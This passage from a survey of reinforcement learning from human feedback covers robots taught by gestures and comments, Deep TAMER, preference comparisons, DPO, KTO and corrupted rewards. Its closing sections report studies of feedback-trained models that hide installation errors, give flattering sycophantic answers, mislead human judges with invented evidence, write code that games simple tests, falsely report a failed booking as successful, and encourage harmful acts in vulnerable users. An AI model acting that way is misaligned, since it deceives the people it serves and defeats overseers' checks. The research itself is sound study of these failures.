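| Environmental reward and instructions | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| Evaluations | 503 | 393 |
| Evaluations and instructions | 103 | 39 |

The instructions also reduced the teacher's total work. The largest number of evaluations and instructions in any session fell from 563 to 159 for sorting and from 568 to 227 for the maze. In a test with a real Baxter robot, instructions cut the average training time from 33 to 25 minutes in a simple version of the sorting task and from 67 to 31 minutes in a more complex one. But there were only four sessions of each kind, and Najar was the teacher in all of them.

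#### When the reward fits more than one meaning

The robot learned what gestures meant less reliably from environmental reward than from evaluations. In the maze, it could often reach the goal equally quickly by going north or east. If the teacher's gesture meant "north" but the robot had already learned to go east, it could conclude that the gesture meant "east". When the teacher gave instructions in only half the squares, learning from environmental reward took about 67,000 steps, far more than with no instructions. The problem disappeared in a maze with only one best action in each square. It also disappeared when the teacher evaluated the robot's actions, because the robot could learn from a head shake that it had misunderstood.

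The robot could tolerate some mistaken instructions because it counted the gestures it had seen in each state and used the most frequent one. It also displayed the stored gesture on its screen so the teacher could correct it. When 30% of instructions were wrong, the simulated robot still learned the maze faster from evaluations and instructions together than from evaluations alone. When 50% were wrong, it took more than four times as long as with no instructions.

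#### Learning the task and the vocabulary together

The Baxter robot was given the meanings of a nod ("right") and a head shake ("wrong") in advance. Jonathan Grizou and colleagues did not give their robot the meanings of the teacher's signals. As Najar and Chetouani describe the work, the robot started with a list of possible tasks and could plan how to perform each one. It then looked for the task and signal meanings that were most consistent with each other. The signals were spoken words in a 2013 study and brain activity in a 2014 one.

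Suppose the can-collecting robot knows that its goal is north, east or west. The teacher says "blip" when it goes north and "blop" when it goes east or west. If the goal is north, "blip" consistently means right and "blop" wrong. If the goal is east, "blop" would have to mean right when the robot goes east and wrong when it goes west. North is therefore the better explanation.

If the only possible goals were north and east, however, the words would fit both equally well, with their meanings reversed. This is the same problem as deciding whether a teacher is right 80% or 20% of the time without independent evidence. The approach also works only if the correct task is on the robot's list. If it isn't, the robot can only choose the wrong task that best fits the teacher's words, and it has no reward that would reveal the mistake.

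### Inferring a reward function from ordinary comments

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers write whatever they liked. They first studied how people teach each other, in a game played by 104 pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen collecting coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values. Colour determined whether a shape gained or lost points, and the type of shape determined how many. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send chat messages.

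Sumers and colleagues sorted the messages into three kinds. Evaluative comments, such as "Keep it up excellent", judged what the learner had done and appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptive comments, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%. Imperative comments, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%, probably because spelling out a good route is harder than describing the valuable shapes. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

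#### From a comment to a reward

Without a large language model to read the comments, Sumers and colleagues built a system that extracted two things from each one. The first was its sentiment, ζ, a number for how positive or negative the words were, which came from software designed for social media posts. The second was a list of features, f, for what the comment was about. A classifier decided which kind of comment it was, and this determined the features:

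- for an evaluation, the shapes the learner had just collected;
- for an imperative, the shapes in the corner the teacher mentioned;
- for a description, the shapes or colours the teacher named.

The learner then assumed that the sentiment reflected the value of those features, plus some random noise:

ζ = f · w + noise

where w lists the unknown value of each kind of shape. It started by assuming that every value was probably between −10 and 10, and updated its estimates after each comment using Bayesian linear regression.

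Suppose a learner collects two pink squares and a blue circle, and the teacher writes a comment with a sentiment of +17. The features are two-thirds pink square and one-third blue circle. With Sumers and colleagues' settings, the estimates rise from 0 to about 20 for pink squares and 10 for blue circles, so the blue circle wrongly gets some of the credit. If the teacher then writes "blue circles are bad" (sentiment −16), the estimate for blue circles falls to about −15. The estimate for pink squares rises to about 32, because pink squares must now account for all the earlier praise. These estimates are far too large to be actual points, but the learner now prefers the right shapes.

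Sumers and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, although the learner models the teacher's comments and not how the teacher would play.

#### Reading between the lines

A literal reading misses much of what a teacher means. Someone who writes just "pink circles" expresses no sentiment, but probably means that pink circles are good. Sumers and colleagues therefore built a "pragmatic" version that treated neutral comments as positive. It also lowered its estimates for any features the teacher had not mentioned, on the grounds that people usually mention what matters.

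They also trained a small neural network to predict the values from the comment and the learner's behaviour, without sorting comments into kinds. They used data from 388 rounds of the human game and created more examples by swapping the colours and shapes in both the messages and the game.

They then recruited 148 new people to teach these three learners. The table shows each learner's average score over the ten rounds, as a percentage of the highest possible score. "Replayed comments" are comments from the original human game, so they did not depend on what the new learner did.

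| Learner | Replayed comments | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one and almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans also saw their scores after each round. Its assumptions helped most with descriptive comments. When Sumers and colleagues trained the learners only on such comments from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

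These results depended on a small vocabulary. The researchers had listed the words people might use for each colour, shape and corner, so the learners did not have to work out what "magenta" referred to. The neural network learned these meanings from data, but it misread negative descriptions because it had seen few of them. Assuming that anything a teacher leaves out is bad would also be risky in other settings, because a person who asks a robot to bring the cups does not necessarily dislike plates.

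#### Correcting a mistaken comment

This system averages new comments with old ones. If a teacher writes that yellow is good, with a sentiment of +13, and later that yellow is bad, with a sentiment of −16, the literal learner values yellow at about −1.5 and is nearly indifferent to it, whereas Krening and Feigh's learner would have switched to the latest instruction. Averaging reduces the effect of an occasional slip, but a teacher who has realised their mistake may need to repeat the correction several times.

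The learners received no points from the game, so they could learn that a comment was wrong only from later comments. Teachers seemed to help with this. Live teaching had no significant advantage over replayed comments on average, but its benefit grew over the rounds, presumably because teachers could see what the learner had misunderstood and respond to it. However, these teachers had seen exactly what each shape was worth, and a teacher who was wrong about the value of yellow would have kept repeating the mistake.

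## 2017 to 2026: neural networks, comparisons and ratings

Sumers and colleagues gave their learner a list of the shapes and colours that could matter. Most earlier learners had also relied on inputs a person had chosen, such as column heights in Tetris or the image features that let the TurtleBot find a pink ball. A deep neural network can learn its own features from raw images, so the designer no longer has to guess what the teacher will care about. But it has many more numbers to adjust and usually needs far more examples than a person has the patience to provide. Some researchers tried to make the network learn more from each button press. Others asked people to compare short recordings and let the learner practise alone in between, an approach that became the basis for training language models.

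### Learning from pixels in fifteen minutes

In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues gave the learner only the last two screens of the Atari game Bowling, or 51,200 numbers. Before the teacher gave any feedback, they trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. This left only a small network for the teacher to train. The program also stored every button press the teacher made and learned from each one repeatedly. It credited each press to what the learner had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, a much wider window than TAMER had used in Mountain Car.

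Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then trained a learner for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals each. On average, the learners outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester by the end. Five other people used the original TAMER, whose linear model learned nothing useful from the same pixels.

Bowling suits this method well because the score arrives long after the throw, while a person can see immediately that a ball is going the wrong way. Algorithms that learned from the score alone had failed at the game even after 50 million steps. The comparison with the trainers is also weaker than it sounds, because each trainer's own score came from only two games.

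Arumugam and colleagues used the same compression trick in Deep COACH. It learned two tasks in Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise, from fewer than 100 signals each, in 10 to 15 minutes. Patrolling is awkward to specify with an ordinary reward function, because a learner rewarded at each corner would stay at one corner and keep collecting the reward. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it patrolled haltingly. Each press covered several recent actions, so feedback on a left turn could also affect a right turn, and the learner sometimes got stuck alternating between them. It also sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

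The only trainers in this study were two of its authors, who slowed the game down to give themselves time to react. The study shows that so little feedback can be enough, but not that most people could get the same result.

### Comparing two clips

A Deep TAMER teacher has to watch the learner throughout, which is impractical if the learner needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by running three processes at once:

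1. The learner practises, using ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says they can't be compared.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward model gives a number to each step in a clip. The program adds these up and converts the totals into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons:

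P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals. If they are 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. If the person then chooses clip 2, the model lowers its predictions for the steps in clip 1 and raises those for clip 2.

The formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better. With a gap of 10, it predicts one in about 22,000 comparisons, so a single accidental answer could badly distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 88% to 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 50% = 84%, and the probability of a mistake never falls below 5%. They counted ties as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the person could not compare.

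With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched learning from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the learner did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour.

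The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, using a simulated teacher, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on clips of early play, so its predictions were unreliable for the situations a better player reached.

#### What a comparison assumes about the teacher

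The method assumes that the teacher's choice depends only on the rewards within each clip, not on when in the clip they occur. It also assumes that all the contractors share one reward function and one error rate.

However, comparing clips does not require a fixed standard. A teacher who becomes harder to please will think less of both clips, but the difference between them stays the same. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

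This advantage has a drawback, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether an ordinary step is worth slightly more or slightly less than zero. If the reward model adds 1 to its prediction for every step, both clips gain the same amount and the predicted choice doesn't change. In a task that ends at the goal, this ambiguity could be enough to create positive circuits. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings from all their tasks, which avoided the problem, although their stated reason was that an ending would reveal information about the task.

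### Real-time ratings since 2025

The idea of comparing nearby behaviour has since improved learning from live ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people who had watched learners play Bowling and two visual search games for five to ten minutes each, continuously scoring them between −1 and 1. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing standards, with people praising exploration at first and later expecting results. Their evidence is a set of plots in which similar-looking clips have different ratings, but lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

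Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings given within five seconds of each other, assuming that a person's standards barely change in that time. Ten ratings in such a window yield 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. They then fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. When the feedback was good, this worked better than predicting the ratings directly. When they also used a vote among all the evaluators' models to judge each pair, the method still worked well when the quality of feedback varied between evaluators, and in the harder games it beat a detailed reward function written by experts.

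A few minutes of live feedback can therefore be very useful, but these learners also received a reward for completing the task, and the best results came from pooling the judgements of 50 people. Physical robots can learn just as quickly when people do more than rate them. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports training with about seven minutes of supervision, but the supervisor took over with a joystick when necessary and so had to be able to drive the robot.

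Robotics researchers still do little testing of these methods with people. *CueLearner* (2025) used programs as teachers in all but its final experiment, because collecting enough human labels would have been impractical. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to open a window. PEBBLE, an established method, did poorly with so few comparisons, while a learner that started from a rough hand-written reward succeeded more often. However, the interface displayed each clip's total reward above it as a reference, so the volunteers were not relying on their judgement alone.

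### From clips to answers

In a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training process. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. It then learns to imitate good answers, mostly written by people. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

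The second stage is behavioural cloning, so this process uses demonstrations as well as evaluations. The demonstrations give the model a reasonable starting policy, and comparisons then improve it.

In the last stage, the model maximises

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model's policy π has moved from π_ref, the policy it had after imitation, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, including ungrammatical ones.

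Many developers now skip the separate reward model. For a given reward function, the policy that maximises this expression is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β). Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in a comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO is simpler than RLHF but makes the same assumptions about the people choosing.

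#### What happened to the long-horizon problem

Judging a whole answer removes several difficulties with button presses. The teacher does not have to react in time, since the feedback clearly refers to the answer on the screen. The model also cannot collect praise by repeating a cycle of actions, because each answer receives one reward and then the episode ends. In effect, the discount factor is 0, as in TAMER.

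Two parts of the problem remain. First, the model chooses an answer's hundreds of tokens one at a time and receives no reward until the last one, so the algorithm has to work out which tokens mattered. Second, most conversations continue after the first answer. The benefit of a useful clarifying question comes in a later turn, and training with a discount factor of 0 accounts for it only if the person comparing the answers does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this use of a zero discount factor an unexplained decision in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

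The difficulty is greater for models that act over many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), an agent operates a computer and receives a single verdict, success or failure, at the end of the task. The judge is another AI model that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it cannot penalize anything the agent did along the way that left no visible trace. The training method corrects for the judge's errors, but it must assume that the judge does better than guessing. Similarly, Advise gains nothing from a teacher whose consistency is 0.5.

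### Learning from single ratings

Comparisons are expensive to collect, but users can easily give a single answer a thumbs up or down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model on these labels. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

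KTO calculates how much more likely an answer has become since training began, r = log(π / π_ref), and compares this with a reference point z₀, the average of r over the answers the model would currently give. The training then maximises

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for an answer labelled good;
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an answer labelled bad.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the two λs set how much each kind of label counts. In a one-step task, r − z₀ is an advantage. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues use one rough estimate of z₀ for all the prompts in a small batch.

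The flat ends of the curve limit the influence of surprising labels. With β = 0.1, a good label on an answer whose r is 50 below the reference point has about a fortieth of the effect it would have at the reference point. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but may also cause it to ignore correct labels on answers that are hard to learn.

#### Results and their limits

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, mostly as judged by GPT-4. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40% after DPO. In another experiment, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. The researchers also prove that when people disagree about two answers, DPO can favour the minority's choice if the original model was much more likely to produce it, whereas a KTO update with equal weights favours the majority's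 choice.

These results are weaker evidence about real ratings than they appear. The researchers took standard sets of comparisons and labelled each preferred answer good and each rejected answer bad, which they acknowledge is naive. Even when they kept only one answer per prompt, its label came from the same kind of data. A person rating a single answer has to decide where "good" begins, and may set a higher standard for easy questions or after a run of excellent answers. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cancel out these differences, but KTO has to assume that one reference point accounts for them.

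KTO's basis in psychology is also looser than its name suggests. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, a typical person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. By default, KTO weights good and bad labels equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good labels slightly more total weight. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics test score by four points, so the reference point is useful for training, but the researchers did not measure how people rate answers.

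KTO has nevertheless become an established alternative to learning from comparisons. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, and *SLIME* (2026) describes it as able to handle extreme imbalances between good and bad examples.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a total for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues used the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people judge clips by something other than this sum. Suppose a robot is six steps from a door and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either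 one, although almost everyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state to a learner that behaves optimally from then on. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second has −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Putting minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance of preferring the first. Unlike the advantage in COACH, regret compares an action with the best one available, so it doesn't depend on how the learner usually behaves.

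#### The evidence for regret

To test this, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would score 0.69. This is roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices a 57% chance instead of 54%, so both models left a lot unexplained. Some of the error was unavoidable because the data included ties.

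Other results support the regret model more strongly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. With few preferences, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model, but with enough data both models succeeded. The researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

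But judging by regret requires more of the teacher, who has to recognise good decisions and know what a position is worth. These participants had learned the rules and played the game themselves. Someone who can't tell that the robot is heading for a dead end will not judge it by its true regret.

#### Mistaking one for the other

Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that if people do judge by regret, a method that assumes they judge by summed reward learns the optimal advantage and wrongly treats it as a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

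With a perfect estimate, the mistake is harmless. No sequence of actions, including a loop, can total more than 0, and the best policy is the same for every discount factor. But a learned estimate contains errors, and comparisons don't determine its zero point. If any loop has a positive total, a learner that doesn't discount the future will stay in it for ever. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to end the episode even when it should keep going.

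In 1,080 simulated runs, adding up the estimates usually worked as well as choosing the action with the highest one. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which approach would do better. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, moved the zero point closer to where it should be. A program that followed the regret model exactly generated all the preferences, so the tests show what would happen if people judged this way.

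Interpreting the reward model's output as an advantage explains more consistently why language models can be trained with a discount factor of 0. If the model has learned an advantage, each score already reflects the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. Developers would not have to change any code. But this assumes that people comparing answers think about later turns, and the delivery-van experiments cannot show whether they do.

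### Choosing which teacher to ask

Christiano and colleagues treated their contractors as interchangeable, but some people make more mistakes than others. Advise learns faster from a more consistent teacher, but *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that less reliable teachers can be more informative, so the most reliable person available is not always the best one to ask.

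They describe each teacher by the rationality β in Jeon and colleagues' formula, in which a teacher makes fewer mistakes as β or the reward gap between the two options grows.

| Teacher | Picks the better option when the gap is 0.5 | Picks the better option when the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 95% |

The first teacher almost always picks the better option, so the learner finds out which option is better but very little about how much better it is. The second teacher makes mistakes much more often when the options are close, so after many questions the learner can estimate the gap between them from this teacher's error rate.

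In a simulated test, an algorithm had to learn how much people valued a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options from 100 comparisons. For each comparison, it could ask any of 21 teachers, whose rationality (β) ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the teacher expected to be most informative worked better than always choosing the most rational one or choosing at random. The algorithm started with highly rational teachers to find out which options were better, then moved to less rational ones to find out by how much.

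This is useful only if the learner needs to know how much better one option is than another. A TAMER learner only has to rank the available actions, but a system that weighs cleanliness against spiciness needs to know how much each matters.

The result also depends on knowing each teacher's β in advance, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap, so a teacher with β = 1 and a gap of 3 makes mistakes as often as one with β = 3 and a gap of 1. If β is unknown, a mistake could mean either that the options are close or that the teacher is careless. The mistakes also have to follow the formula, becoming rarer as the gap grows. Someone who misunderstands "vegan" will make the same mistake however large the gap is.

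## 2017 to 2026: teachers whose mistakes lean in one direction

Someone who misunderstands "vegan" makes systematic errors, meaning errors that lean in one direction. Unlike random errors, they do not average out as the learner collects more evaluations.

Suppose the can-collecting robot can either take cans to the recycling bin or push them under the sofa, which is quicker. Two teachers compare clips of the two methods. One sees everything but is careless, and prefers the bin 70% of the time. The other sees only the floor, and prefers the sofa 70% of the time because the floor is clear sooner. The learner assumes each teacher is right 70% of the time. After 10 comparisons from either teacher that split 7 to 3, it calculates odds of (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the more popular method. After 50 comparisons that split 35 to 15, the odds are about 23 million to 1. The learner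 is then almost certain of the right method if the careless teacher made the comparisons, but equally certain of the wrong one if the other teacher did.

The learner cannot tell from the comparisons which kind of teacher it has. Asking more people helps only if some of them can see what the original teacher cannot.

### Rewards that are wrong in particular places

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) generalized this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the learner observes, and connect the two with a corruption function whose effect can vary by state. The function may leave the reward unchanged in most states, but a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward while doing nothing useful. The same framework covers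 a deceived supervisor or a bug in a scoring program.

If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no learner can do well in general. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible true reward function R, there is an opposite function, 1 − R, and a corruption function that makes the two look identical to the learner. A policy that earns 8 out of 10 under one earns 2 out of 10 under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, as a result, every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall. In their example, the robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false or the shower is fine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

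They then made the problem much easier. In their example, at most two states were corrupt, most states had fairly high rewards, and the learner could go to any state and stay there. Even so, a learner that knew about the corruption and tried to maximise true reward could do as badly as one that treated every observed reward as true. With ten states that might be corrupt, both could fall short by 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The learner that knew about the corruption still prefers some state on the evidence it has, and it cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

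They propose letting the learner get information about a state while it is in other states. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. If it could also receive reports about the shower in other rooms, it could compare them. The learner can work out the true reward of a state if it receives a report from a room it knows to be safe, or from more than twice as many rooms as could be corrupt. With at most two corrupt rooms, five reports are enough, because at least three will be correct and agree with each other.

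This works for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the robot is. A person's mistaken belief stays the same wherever they are, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. They also suggest optimising less hard. If 100 options look good but two are not, a learner that picks among them at random chooses a bad one 2% of the time, while a learner that always takes the highest score may choose a bad one every time.

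### Separating a person's goals from their errors

A designer might hope to learn the teacher's errors from data along with the teacher's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching a person's behaviour is not enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns goals into actions, including all the person's biases. Suppose someone always drives the robot to the desk. Several pairs of goals and planners fit equally well:

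- the person wants the cans on the desk and plans sensibly;
- the person wants to avoid those cans and always does the opposite of what would help;
- the person has no goals and drives to the desk regardless.

All three predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation cannot rule any of them out.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation with no goals is probably simpler than either, because an accurate account of human biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate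 more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation with no goals is simpler, but they do not prove it.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

#### Whether this applies to evaluations

The theorems are about a person acting in a task, but pressing a button is also behaviour, so the same argument applies. A teacher who approves of putting cans in the recycling bin may want them there, or may want them under the sofa and approve of whatever the teacher dislikes. Advise had a version of this problem when the teacher's consistency was unknown. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also treats the impossibility result as relevant to RLHF, because preferences are one kind of human action from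 which a learner infers a reward.

Evaluations allow the designer to escape the impossibility result by assuming that people usually prefer the better clip, which is fairly believable. If people see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons reveal the total reward of every sequence of states, up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. The designer can also tell teachers what the buttons mean, which makes perverse readings unlikely. But a teacher who knows what +1 means can still give the wrong evaluation if they are mistaken about what the robot did.

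### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues examined this last problem. In their model, the state is what really happened and the observation is what the person saw. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and compares two attempts by their average return under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the person saw everything, so it trains the learner to do whatever looks best to the person.

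One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user to read. It first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install a package called CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes not being told about it.

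Suppose the installation works half the time. If the user finds no message about CUDA, they think it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). They therefore value this log at −2, the average, which is better than the −4 they give a visible failure.

| What the assistant does | True average return | How it looks to the user |
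|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors because hiding them looks better than showing them, even though it is worse. This changes once a user who sees no error message thinks the probability of a hidden error is above 5/6, because a missing message then looks worse than an admitted failure.

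More suspicion can make the assistant's behavior worse. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the user's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but this user estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. The user estimates the return from trying CUDA with errors shown at −2.5, which is its true value. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing so shows the user that it is hiding nothing.

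Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of the two, provided that the state fully determines what the person sees and the best policy does not look best to them. The same holds for DPO. The problem would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave and reasoned perfectly, because their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, but such a user is unrealistic.

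### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also reward the wrong thing even when they see the full answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

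OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

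This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. The episode is good evidence that ordinary commercial training can make a model sycophantic, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could not reveal the error if users' approval was the source of it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

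OpenAI promised several changes:

- treating problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good;
- adding tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early;
- revising how it collects feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

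The last change should help when a user enjoys flattery today and regrets it next month, but it will help less with errors the user never discovers.

### Experiments on training for approval

Researchers had already produced similar effects deliberately, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at its task or only makes it look better. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, to imitate how people had checked programs in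 a pilot study.

Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
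| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. They had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. In the first row, people's verdicts were right 57% of the time before training and 42% afterwards, which is worse than chance. The teacher's consistency, which Advise treats as fixed, fell because training had changed what people had to judge.

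Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

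The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting respond well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

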